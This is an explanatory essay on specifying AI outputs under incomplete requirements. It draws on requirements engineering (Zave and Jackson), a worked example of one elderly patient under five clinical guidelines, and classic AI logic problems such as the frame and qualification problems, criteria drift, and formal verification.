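# Specifying what an AI system should produce when requirements are incomplete and experts conflict

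## What it means to specify an AI system's output

Specifying an AI system's output means saying, before the system starts work, what would count as a good result. Software engineers have faced the same task for decades, and the field of requirements engineering studies how to turn what people want into a description that someone can build from. The task matters more now that people give AI systems work that used to need an expert, such as reviewing a contract or drafting a treatment plan. The people who request such work can rarely say in full what they want. Nobody thinks of some requirements until an output violates them, and competent experts sometimes ask for things that no single output can provide. Writers on AI safety worry about an extreme case of this problem. Kaindl and Ferdigg, in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, report the concern that even a benevolent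 superhuman system may do serious harm if people cannot specify its objective precisely.

### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson supplied a vocabulary for this in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They start from the premise that requirements concern the world outside the computer. In her account of the paper, Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

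A requirement is a condition in the world that someone wants the result to bring about or respect. A specification is the statement of what to produce that the system or its builder receives. A domain assumption is a claim about the world that must be true if meeting the specification is to satisfy the requirement. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that condenses the 1997 definitions, sorts the three by grammatical mood. Requirements and specifications express wishes, while a domain assumption states how things are with or without the machine, so it can be false.

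Zave and Jackson tie the three together in one relation:

D, S ⊢ R

Here D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements, and ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. If the assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification, then the requirements hold. According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), Zave and Jackson consider the requirements work complete once someone has found a suitable D and S, after which building the machine is largely a technical matter.

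Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. A visitor drops a coin in a slot and pushes a barrier, which then turns by itself and nudges the visitor in. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying and that anyone who has paid be allowed to enter. Neither requirement can serve as a specification for the controlling software, because both concern entries and the software receives no signal when someone enters. It receives signals for coins and pushes, and it can send only "lock" and "unlock". Under Jackson and Zave's rules, a specification may mention only events that reach the machine, constrain only events that the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened.

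The software can meet the first requirement because of how the turnstile works. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier if the lock and unlock signals alternate properly. The software therefore satisfies the requirement if it never lets pushes outnumber coins. It can do this by keeping the barrier locked while the two counts are equal and unlocking it while there is an unused coin, as long as the barrier locks again before the next visitor can push.

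The assumptions, the specification and the requirements can each be wrong while the other two are right. If a parent and child squeeze through on one push, the assumption that pushes and entries alternate is false, and two people enter the zoo for one coin even though the software met its specification. If the specification is "unlock on a coin, lock after the next push", with no counting, a teacher who pays thirty coins for a class gets only one child through the gate. Jackson and Zave had such teachers in mind when they chose not to require that payments and entries alternate. If the zoo's only requirement were that nobody enter without paying, a permanently locked turnstile would satisfy it. No machine can guarantee the second requirement if it is taken strictly, since a police cordon or a change of mind may keep a paying visitor out, so Jackson and Zave weaken it to require only that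 the machine itself not prevent the entry.

The locked turnstile passes the test D, S ⊢ R. An engineer can use this test to check a specification against written requirements, but not against wishes that nobody wrote down. The test also cannot determine how broad the requirements should be. Jackson and Zave ask whether the turnstile problem is about admitting visitors or about the zoo's profitability, in which case the developers might recommend selling the land. They settle the question by fixing in advance a list of the events that the requirements may mention, and a person has to choose that list.

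Assumptions about how people behave are often less reliable than assumptions about a barrier. *Problem Frame Transformations* (Seater and Daniel Jackson, 2006) derives a specification for a traffic light on a stretch of road where cars from both directions share one lane. The requirement is that cars going opposite ways are never on the stretch together. The control unit can only send pulses to the lamps, so the derivation needs two assumptions: that the pulses determine which lights drivers see, and that drivers who see no green light stay off the road. For simplicity, the paper also ignores the time drivers take to react and clear the stretch, and so leaves out the yellow light. On a real road, that simplification could cause the collisions that the requirement is meant to prevent.

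With machine learning, the specification is harder to find because developers train the behaviour from data instead of writing it out. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the relation to a simulated car that detects pedestrians with a trained model and brakes by fixed rules. They varied the pedestrians, their clothing and the weather, and found that the car sometimes failed to brake for children, for people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. On their reading, a failure is evidence of incomplete assumptions, of vague or unrealistic requirements, or of a specification that does not adequately reflect the requirements. Developers can respectively state the conditions under which the system should work, restate the requirement, or change the system. Excluding extreme fog from the stated conditions, for example, restores the entailment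 on paper, but it protects pedestrians only if someone keeps the car off foggy roads. The search covers only the features that someone has thought to vary, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that it finds every failure.

### The forms a specification takes

The turnstile's specification is a few lines of logic. For today's AI systems, a specification may take several forms. A prompt is the text of instructions that a user or developer gives the model along with the task. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points, that a person or another model uses to grade the output; HealthBench, for instance, consists of medical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. A reward function assigns a number to each output or action, and training adjusts the model to increase that number. A formal contract states in logic what must be true before and after a program runs, so that software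 can check the program against it. Written principles are general statements of how a model should behave, which developers use in training or give the model for judging drafts. Several of these usually apply at once. For example, a physician who types a prompt adds to a specification that the developer began months earlier with rewards and principles, most of which the physician has never seen.

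None of these forms settles what makes an output correct. Berry argues in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* that neither the literature nor the practice of AI development makes clear what a requirements specification for an AI must be for anyone to decide whether an implementation is correct. He proposes specifying the measures people use to evaluate the AI, along with criteria for acceptable values of those measures. This gives developers something to test against, but they can overlook a requirement just as easily when they choose the measures.

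### Omission, misstatement and disobedience

People often complain that an AI system did not do what they wanted, but this can mean at least three different faults. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who builds a travel adviser. The prompt sets out the task and a friendly tone, and tells the model not to handle bookings. A user asks for a week in China in July. If the answer leaves out visas and the prompt never mentioned them, the developer has omitted a requirement. If the developer then adds "always remind the user about visas", people planning a weekend in their own country will get visa reminders too. The developer has now stated the requirement wrongly, because it applies only to travel abroad. If the prompt correctly asks for visa reminders only for travel abroad and the model still leaves them out of the China answer, the model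 has failed to follow the instruction.

Adding the missing requirement to the specification and running the system again helps to identify why an output was bad. If the output improves, the specification was incomplete. If the output still violates the requirement, the system is not following the specification. If the output meets the requirement and the user is still unhappy for good reason, the requirement itself is wrong.

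Yang and colleagues ran a similar trial on a larger scale. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), wrote prompts that each stated some of the requirements and left out others, and checked the outputs with automated graders that agreed with human judgment 95.6% of the time. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases the models still met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, at 70.7%, and much worse on requirements that apply only under some condition, at 22.9%. Visa reminders and weather warnings are conditional requirements, as are many of the requirements that matter most in medicine.

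A model that met an unstated requirement could also stop meeting it after an update. When OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with the next, the newer version was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text if the prompt had not asked for it. A developer who had tested the prompt on the older version and found it satisfactory would have had no reason to test it again.

Stating every requirement does not solve the problem, at least for the models in this study. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of requirements in a prompt from one to 19, compliance with the stated requirements fell by up to 19%. The newest model they tested was o3-mini, which has since been superseded several times, and in their comparison stronger models met more of the unstated requirements. The exact percentages have therefore probably changed, but the difference between the faults does not depend on them.

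The subject here is specifications that omit or misstate requirements. A perfectly obedient system would not remove either error, and would still produce the locked turnstile. Disobedience is a separate problem for those who train and test models.

### The running case: one patient, five guidelines

Treating disease is a case where experts have already written down most of the requirements. In a clinical practice guideline, a panel of experts sets out how to treat a disease, usually one disease at a time. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, 2005) examines what happens when several guidelines apply to one patient. It applies the guidelines for five diseases together to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman. She has osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting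 narrowing of the airways), all of moderate severity.

They tried to keep the result simple and cheap. Where the guidelines left a choice, they picked generic drugs with the fewest daily doses and the least potential for harm, and they preferred drugs that served more than one condition. The plan they arrived at was still a heavy one:

| Part of the plan | What following every guideline required |
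|---|---|
| Medicines | 12 |
| Doses | 19 a day, at five different times, plus one weekly tablet |
| Cost of medicines | $406.45 a month, or $4,877 a year, without drug insurance |
| Activities other than taking medicine | 14, with all the dietary advice counted as one |
| Check-ups | in theory, two to four primary care visits and one eye examination a year |

Parts of the plan also worked against each other. The naproxen she would take for her joints can raise her blood pressure and weaken the diuretic meant to lower it, and taking it with her daily aspirin increases the risk of bleeding. The diuretic may also make one of her diabetes drugs less effective. The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline cautions that some patients with advanced nerve damage in the feet should avoid it. These two recommendations could contradict each other only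 if she has such damage, and the description of the patient doesn't specify whether she does.

The patient in the study is hypothetical, so Boyd and colleagues could not measure whether the plan would have harmed her, and the drugs and prices are those of 2005. Although the exercise was to follow the guidelines to the letter, they had to use their own clinical judgment wherever a guideline was not explicit. The diabetes guideline, for example, recommended controlling blood sugar without naming the drugs to use. Other clinicians might have arrived at a slightly different regimen, though Boyd and colleagues expect it would have been about as complex.

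An AI system could be asked to write this woman a single treatment plan. The obvious specification is a prompt with the five guidelines attached and an instruction to follow them all. The system produces a document, but the requirements concern the woman, who wants to avoid a broken hip and a dangerous drop in blood sugar and to keep running her own life. Whether the document meets those requirements depends on the domain assumptions, including that she can pay for the medicines and will take nineteen doses a day at the right hours. Boyd and colleagues doubt the last assumption, warning that the burden may be unsustainable and that she may find it hard to manage the treatment on her own.

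A system that returned their 12-medicine plan would have obeyed the prompt. If the plan is bad for her, part of the reason is what the guidelines leave out. Boyd and colleagues reviewed guidelines for nine common chronic diseases, including her five, and found that none of them covered the burden that treatment as a whole places on patients and their caregivers.

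## Why lists of requirements stay incomplete

The guidelines leave out the total burden of treatment. A panel could fix that omission, and the next one, by adding a paragraph. Whether the panel would ever finish depends on why the omissions occur. They have several causes, and better rules address only some of them.

### Preconditions that nobody can finish listing

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition that must hold for an action to have its intended effect. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, illustrated it with a rowboat in *Circumscription* (1980). A rowboat will get someone across a river if the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions to this rule until it is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

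The same difficulty arises with the woman's weekly osteoporosis tablet. Patients have to take the usual type on an empty stomach with plain water, then stay upright for half an hour. She must not take calcium at the same time, and her kidneys must work well enough. A leaflet can list all this, but it probably does not mention that she must be able to get the tablet out of its foil with arthritic hands, or that she must know what day of the week it is.

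McCarthy's remedy is a general rule: a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. He writes rules of this type in logic. For moving a block x onto a block y in situation s, the rule is:

∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))

In McCarthy's example, moving block x onto y succeeds if nothing prevents the move. Separate sentences list the known obstacles, such as another block on top of x. McCarthy then assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts, an assumption he calls circumscription. A reasoner using it can conclude that a boat is usable, then withdraw that conclusion if someone reports a leak. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because whatever follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added.

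The rule shortens the specification so much that "The tablet protects her bones unless something prevents it", with half a dozen known obstacles, would fit on a card. McCarthy points out, however, that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Convention guarantees this in a puzzle, but someone actually standing on a river bank should treat the conclusion as a hypothesis, and so should the woman's doctor. McCarthy thinks probabilities would not help much, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before it occurs to them that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

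### Indirect effects

The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects. The woman's diuretic makes her pass more urine, so she may get up at night, fall in the dark and break the hip that the osteoporosis tablet is supposed to protect. Each step is common knowledge, but somebody has to connect them. A program can do this if people state each causal link once, but it can only follow the links they have stated.

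Even a known side effect may be hard to account for in a list of requirements. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) cites estimates that self-driving cars emit 21% less carbon in operation because they drive more efficiently. They also make travel less tiring, so people travel more, and estimates of the increase range from 2% to 47%. With manufacturing, extra travel and new infrastructure included, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than electric cars with drivers. An engineer who required lower operating emissions from each car could meet that requirement and still increase total emissions.

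### How many situations there are

If the right treatment depends on k features that a patient either has or lacks, there are 2^k possible situations. The woman's five diseases allow 32 combinations, and the nine diseases that Boyd and colleagues reviewed allow 512. Twenty features allow 1,048,576. A physician who spent one minute on each combination would need about two years, working nonstop, to cover twenty features and more than two thousand years to cover thirty.

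Nobody writes guidelines this way, because one general rule can cover many situations. A rule such as "no naproxen in kidney failure" mentions only one feature, so it rules out naproxen in half of the million situations. If each of the twenty features affected the treatment independently of the others, twenty such rules would be enough.

Rubrics also use a short list to cover many cases. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes expert tasks whose rubrics have an average of 18 criteria. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the highest possible total. Eighteen criteria allow 262,144 patterns of marks, and 18 weights are enough to score all of them.

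The saving disappears when features interact. A weighted sum gives a recommendation of naproxen the same credit whatever else is in the plan, although its merit depends on whether the woman also takes aspirin and a diuretic. Rules for combinations of features can account for this. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so covering every single feature, pair and triple would take 1,350 rules, which a determined panel could write. If interactions of every size matter, there are 1,048,575 possible rules, and writing them all would save no work compared with the table.

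Medicine probably lies somewhere between these extremes. The woman's 12 medicines form 66 pairs and 220 triples, most of them presumably harmless. But physicians watch for at least one triple, because a painkiller like naproxen, a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor (a common blood-pressure drug) can together damage the kidneys. Someone has to find out which of the other triples matter, and can't do so by reading twelve separate leaflets. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) similarly note that rules for scoring texts become more complex as the data become more varied, because the rules have to account for interacting criteria.

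A very general criterion, such as "the treatment is appropriate for this patient", avoids the counting altogether. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into medical answers and tested whether rubrics detected them. Specific criteria gave the grader concrete facts to check but could not anticipate every clinically relevant error. Generic criteria covered more errors but relied on what the grader already knew, and the grades were noisier. For example, a grader must know the right dose to notice that a treatment with the wrong dose is not "appropriate". Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, even though the clinicians who reviewed them agreed unanimously.

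### Words without sharp boundaries

Suppose the panel adds a rule against "excessive treatment burden". Nineteen doses a day may well be excessive, and one dose is not. If a doctor removes doses one at a time, there is no obvious point at which the burden stops being excessive.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) use the puzzle of how many grains make a heap to set out three positions. Epistemicism holds that there is an exact number of doses at which the burden becomes excessive, but people do not know it. More information might reveal it, and Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with attempts to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Ontic incomparabilism denies that there is such a number, so even someone who knew everything about the woman would have no grounds for drawing the line at twelve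 rather than eleven. Semantic indeterminism holds that a community of speakers sets the boundary, so one clinic could draw it at eight doses and another at twelve without either being mistaken.

Dobbe and colleagues call epistemicism counterintuitive and argue that mathematical formalism cannot resolve the vagueness without deliberation among the people affected. A clinic can write "at most ten doses a day" whichever view is right. If epistemicism is true, a correct boundary already exists, and ten may be the wrong number. On the other two views, there is no existing boundary to get wrong, so the clinic is making a decision, which can be wise or foolish.

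Precise wording does not protect a rule for good, because a word that is clear in every known case can become unclear in one that nobody foresaw. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to statutes with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but its drafters may never have considered roller skates or a toy car. Even a numerical limit such as "at most ten doses a day" becomes unclear for a skin patch that releases a drug continuously for a week, which could count as one dose, seven doses, or none on most days.

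### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

An experienced geriatrician may watch the woman cross the room and decide that she is too frail for the recommended exercise, without being able to state the rule behind that decision. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) quote Michael Polanyi's summary of this phenomenon, "we can know more than we can tell", in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. They add that empirical studies of work have repeatedly found people doing more than their prescribed tasks. Boyd and colleagues had to do the same when they fell back on clinical judgment to complete the woman's plan.

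People who commission software have a similar problem. According to a review of the field, *Reconsidering Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2025), they usually cannot state all their requirements early on, and the missing ones emerge when developers put the parts together or test them. The review does not separate requirements that people could not express from those they forgot, so it supports the general point about incompleteness more than it supports Polanyi's in particular.

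Experts may still be able to pass on knowledge they cannot state. The geriatrician could sort five hundred patients into frail and not frail, and a model could learn from her answers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that machine learning can encode procedures that people find hard to describe. The examples then serve as the specification, but they do not establish how to classify a patient who resembles none of the five hundred.

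### Criteria that people find only when they see an output

The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in 1973 that people cannot fully state some social policy problems before they begin to solve them. They called these problems "wicked". Pérez-Ortiz contrasts them with "tame" problems, such as puzzles, which have stable objectives and an agreed test of success. The woman's treatment is a partly wicked problem, since she may not know how much she minds taking medicine five times a day until she has done it for a month.

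In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed something similar among people who build software on language models. Nine practitioners had to define automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to find their criteria. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs wanted to require this only of most names. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift".

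They suspect that more time would not have stopped the drift, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. The study couldn't test this because each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is long obsolete, but a better model would not necessarily make users clearer about what they want. Two years later, Chopra and colleagues watched 12 practitioners discover criteria in the same piecemeal way, and one practitioner asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?"

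People may also change their minds after using an output. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people for two weeks and collected 182 of their conversations with AI systems. Some revised their ratings after trying the advice, which in one case was a recipe. The clearest change was in how much they trusted the answers. Eight people are too few to show how common this is.

A larger study gives some reason to doubt that criteria drift very much. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately (reliability was 0.59, where 1 is perfect). One person's rating would have had to move about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to confidently count as a real change of mind. The average rating rose by only 0.44 points, which may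 be chance, and the relative weight that people gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable. Much of what looks like drift could therefore be inconsistency in applying the same criteria. However, participants rated eight fixed dimensions, so the study could not show whether they would discover new ones.

If criteria appear only with the outputs, one response is to keep adding them, as Rezaei and colleagues did while training a model. At each step, a second model compared pairs of answers, looked for differences that the rubric did not cover and turned them into new criteria. The resulting model did up to 8% better than one trained on the original human-written rubrics alone. They also prove that missing criteria introduce an error into a training step that is at most proportional to the total weight of those criteria. An incomplete rubric can therefore be good enough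 if what it omits matters little. The proof assumes that a complete set of criteria exists and that their scores add up. Criteria drift casts doubt on the first assumption, and drug interactions are a counterexample to the second.

### Four meanings of "intractable"

When people call complete specification intractable, they may be making any of four claims. The causes of incompleteness support them to different degrees:

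| Claim | Causes that support it | Main difficulty for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The list never ends | Preconditions, indirect effects, open texture, criteria drift | A short rule can cover an endless list |
| The list is too long to write | Interacting features, and perhaps tacit knowledge | Most features may not interact |
| The result is too costly to check | Interacting features, indirect effects | Many particular systems are easy to check |
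| There is no fact to state | Vagueness on some accounts, and perhaps criteria drift | People can settle the matter by a decision |

An endless list can still be specified completely, as "divisible by two" does for the even numbers. "Unless something prevents it" also covers an endless list, but it provides no method for deciding whether a given case falls under it. The qualification problem is hard because nobody has such a method for rowboats or tablets.

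El-Mhamdi and colleagues define a formal specification as a program that checks whether any other program is correct, and they measure the specification's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can do this. They report an unproved conjecture that many tasks need more than a million lines. Programmers have written software longer than that. A million-line specification of good prescribing would be too expensive for most purposes, but people could write it if they knew what to put in it.

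Checking can take a lot of work even when the specification is short. "No harmful combination of drugs" is five words, but trying every combination of twenty drugs takes over a million tests. Rice's theorem also shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Taken literally, El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition requires a checker that usually cannot exist. Engineers avoid this problem by supplying the program with a proof that a computer can check.

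A panel with unlimited time and computing power could gather and write down all the facts, so its list would stay incomplete only where there is no fact to state. Ontic incomparabilism directly supports the claim that such cases exist. Semantic indeterminism supports it until a community settles how to use the word. Criteria drift supports it if people create their criteria while grading, but not if they are discovering criteria they already held. Shankar and colleagues' observations fit both descriptions. Tacit knowledge does not support it, because the geriatrician's judgment about a patient is a fact that anyone can learn by asking her, even if she cannot explain it.

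### Systems with complete specifications

Some useful software has a full formal specification. The compiler CompCert, which translates source code into processor instructions, has a computer-checked proof that the translation preserves the source program's behaviour. The operating-system kernel seL4, the core program that controls access to the hardware, has a proof that its code behaves as described in an abstract specification.

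These projects succeeded partly because they deal with things people designed. A programming language has a definition, so compiler writers can reason about every valid program without meeting anything like the sea monster. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want developers to build more systems like this by dividing large ones into narrow modules with stated functions. Their example is SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of any piece of data. Because it does only one thing, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and much other software relies on it.

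The woman's doctor could use a module of this kind to check a list of her medicines and flag every pair that appears in an agreed table of interactions. Programmers could specify the module completely and prove it correct. It would flag the naproxen and the aspirin if the table contained that pair, but it would miss the ibuprofen she buys at the supermarket and never mentions. The proof also wouldn't show whether the table is complete, or whether relief from joint pain is worth some risk of bleeding.

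A formal correctness proof covers only the specification, not the domain assumptions or the requirements. The CompCert compiler will faithfully translate a program that calculates the wrong dose, and the proof for the seL4 kernel assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled. Narrow modules make the specification easier to write, but someone still has to decide what the whole system is for.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that this leaves much out. They consider tasks such as translation, drafting emails and recommending content extremely hard to specify, because the specification would be too long or people would not agree on it. For such tasks, they propose specifying how people should make the decision. Societies have written down who may change the law and by what procedure, even though they have never managed to write down the correct punishment for every crime. A hospital could similarly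 set out who decides whether the woman keeps taking naproxen, and whom they must consult, without specifying the right answer.

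## Stating what must stay the same

Suppose the woman's doctor asks an AI system to replace her naproxen with a painkiller that is safer to take with aspirin. The system returns a plan that adds a suitable painkiller but drops her osteoporosis tablet. The doctor never asked it to keep the tablet, and would probably have thought it silly to do so. People who request a change usually mention only what should be different, and expect nearly everything else to stay the same. A statement that something must stay the same is called a frame condition. AI researchers found in the 1960s that writing out these statements in logic takes a huge amount of space, and they later found ways to shorten them.

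### Painting and moving

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the problem in 1969. They wanted to prove in logic that one person can reach another by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof failed because their premises did not imply that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number. They had to add this as a separate premise, and they expected longer sequences of actions to need many more.

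The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses a simpler example with two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A is red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the rules. The rule for painting guarantees that A is blue immediately after it is painted. Neither that rule nor the rule for moving excludes a change of colour during the move. A conclusion follows logically only if it is true in every world where the premises are true, and these premises are also true in a world where moving an object to the garden turns it green.

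Two more rules, called frame axioms, exclude that world:

- If x has colour c before Move(x, p), it has colour c afterwards.
- If x is at position p before Paint(x, c), it is at position p afterwards.

In general, every pair of an action and a property needs a frame axiom unless the action changes the property. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties need almost M × N frame axioms. For example, 100 actions and 1,000 properties make 100,000 pairs. If each action changes five properties, 500 pairs involve a change and the other 99,500 need frame axioms. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) puts the total at about twice M × N, because a pair may need one axiom for the property staying true and another for it staying false.

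The woman's plan shows how quickly the number of frame axioms grows. Even if the only actions are changing the dose of each of her twelve medicines, and the only properties are the twelve doses, the plan requires 132 frame axioms, such as "changing the dose of aspirin does not change the dose of the diuretic". Each is trivial, and the technical frame problem is how to state them all briefly. Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how anyone can tell which facts are relevant to a task.

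### "And nothing else changes"

Software engineers face the same problem when they specify procedures. Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter examined it in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (1995), using the example of a procedure that enrols a student in a course. Such a specification has a precondition, which must be true before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. The precondition might be that the course has a free place, and the postcondition that the student is on the course list. On the loose reading, any program that makes the postcondition true is correct, even one that also deletes the student's grades. The tight reading adds the unwritten condition that nothing else changes.

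People who write specifications nearly always intend the tight reading, but they cannot mean it literally. If the university's database also stores the number of students on each course, enrolling someone has to change that number. No system could keep the count correct while changing only the course list. The doctor's prompt would be impossible to satisfy for the same reason if it added "change nothing else" and the plan included the monthly cost of the medicines. The tight reading also makes specifications harder to combine, because two authors who each add "and nothing else changes" forbid each other's changes.

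Many specification languages therefore have a "modifies" clause, in which the author lists what the procedure may change. In ACSL, a language for writing contracts for C programs, the clause begins with "assigns". *AutoACSL* (2026) describes the clause as a guarantee that anything the author does not list remains unchanged. This one line replaces the frame axioms for everything else in the program. For the enrolment procedure, the author would list the course list and the count.

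This simple clause is too permissive in two ways. If it names the whole course list as something that may change, a program may remove other students while adding the new one. The author can prevent this by naming only this student's place on the course. Procedures that do different things in different cases are harder to handle. Suppose the procedure puts the student on a waiting list when the course is full. The clause must then name both lists, which also permits a program to enrol the student and empty the waiting list. To forbid that, the author must add that the waiting list stays the same if there is room, and that the course list stays the same if there is none. These are frame axioms again, and a procedure with ten cases, each changing a different thing, would need 90 of them. Borgida and colleagues proposed stating, for each property, what would have to happen for it to change,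 which is how Reiter had already solved the frame problem in logic.

*Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "unchanged" in these clauses. The observational meaning requires a value to be the same at the end as at the beginning, while the operational meaning requires that the program never alter it. A program that meets the operational condition also meets the observational one, but the reverse is not true. For example, a hospital program could meet the observational condition even if it switched off a patient's allergy warning and switched it on again before finishing. The paper adopts the observational meaning, which is also standard in ACSL. This meaning suits a calculation that nobody can interrupt, but it suits the woman's case less well. A plan could stop her aspirin for two weeks and then restart it, and her list of medicines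 would still count as unchanged.

### Assuming that things stay as they are

Most people assume that a thing stays as it was unless they have evidence that it changed, rather than reasoning with thousands of frame axioms. Logicians call this assumption the common sense law of inertia. Nobody can list all the exceptions to the law in advance. Moving an object into a pot of paint, for example, changes its colour. Ordinary logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions because adding facts never removes a conclusion, the same limitation that led McCarthy to circumscription.

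McCarthy tried to use circumscription here too, as Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. McCarthy wrote axioms under which a thing keeps its properties after an action unless something is abnormal. A reasoner then assumes as little abnormality as the facts allow. He hoped this would give the right answers for a world of blocks that someone can move and paint, but it did not.

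Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, who were then at Yale, explained the failure with a much simpler example, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. Firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Two stories fit these facts with as little abnormality as possible:

| Action | Expected story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
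| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | Nothing changes | The gun becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | Fred dies | Nothing changes |

Both stories contain two changes. The exception to inertia is Fred's death in the first story and the gun's unexplained unloading in the second. McCarthy's method ranks one story above another only if the higher-ranked story's exceptions are part of the other's, so it cannot rank these two. A person immediately chooses the first, knowing that waiting does not unload a gun.

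An instruction to change as little as possible can leave an AI system with the same kind of tie. If the doctor asks for the fewest changes that remove the bleeding risk from taking naproxen with aspirin, dropping either drug is one change. Counting changes does not take into account that the patient may be taking the aspirin to prevent a heart attack.

Some researchers answered the Yale example by stating what can cause each change. Others returned to the frame default, a rule Reiter had proposed in 1980. If Alice is in the room and Bob walks in, the default lets us conclude that Alice is still there unless something known contradicts it. Many researchers thought the Yale example had ruled out this approach too. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had restated their example with a different default, one about abnormality, so their argument did not refute the frame default.

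The frame default became useful after researchers noticed in 1987 that rules in the programming language Prolog resemble Reiter's defaults. Later programs of this type, written for answer set solvers, handle the shooting correctly because their rules work in only one direction. In ordinary logic, "firing a loaded gun kills Fred" also implies that if Fred survives, the gun was not loaded, and this backward step makes the unintended story possible. The programs can derive Fred's death from the firing of a loaded gun, but they cannot derive from his survival that the gun was unloaded. By 2001, engineers had used the frame default in a Space Shuttle program that checked whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre when several parts of its control system failed.

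### Reiter's successor state axiom

Andrew Haas was among those who wrote axioms stating what can cause each change. Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (1990) gives one of Haas's axioms: if a robot was holding an object before an action and no longer holds it afterward, the action was putting the object down. So the robot keeps hold of the object while it walks, opens doors or paints a chair, and nobody has to write a separate axiom for each of these actions. Logicians call such statements explanation closure axioms.

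Reiter's solution of 1991 combines them with the ordinary rules about effects. The author first collects all the ways in which an action can make a property F true and all the ways in which one can make it false. Brachman and Levesque write the result as follows:

F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P_F(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N_F(x, a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. P_F stands for the conditions under which a makes F true of x, and N_F for the conditions under which a makes it false. The formula, called the successor state axiom for F, means that F is true of x after the action if and only if either the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

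For colour, the only action that matters is painting:

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ≡ a = paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (d ≠ c ∧ a = paint(x, d)))

Under this axiom, an object has colour c after an action if the action was painting it that colour, or if it already had colour c and the action was not painting it a different colour. If somebody paints A blue, A is blue by the first condition. If somebody then moves A to the garden, A is still blue by the second condition, because it was already blue and moving it is not painting it a different colour. A also stays blue when somebody elects a prime minister or turns on a light, though the axiom mentions neither action.

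The method also solves the Yale example. A gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it stays loaded and Fred dies.

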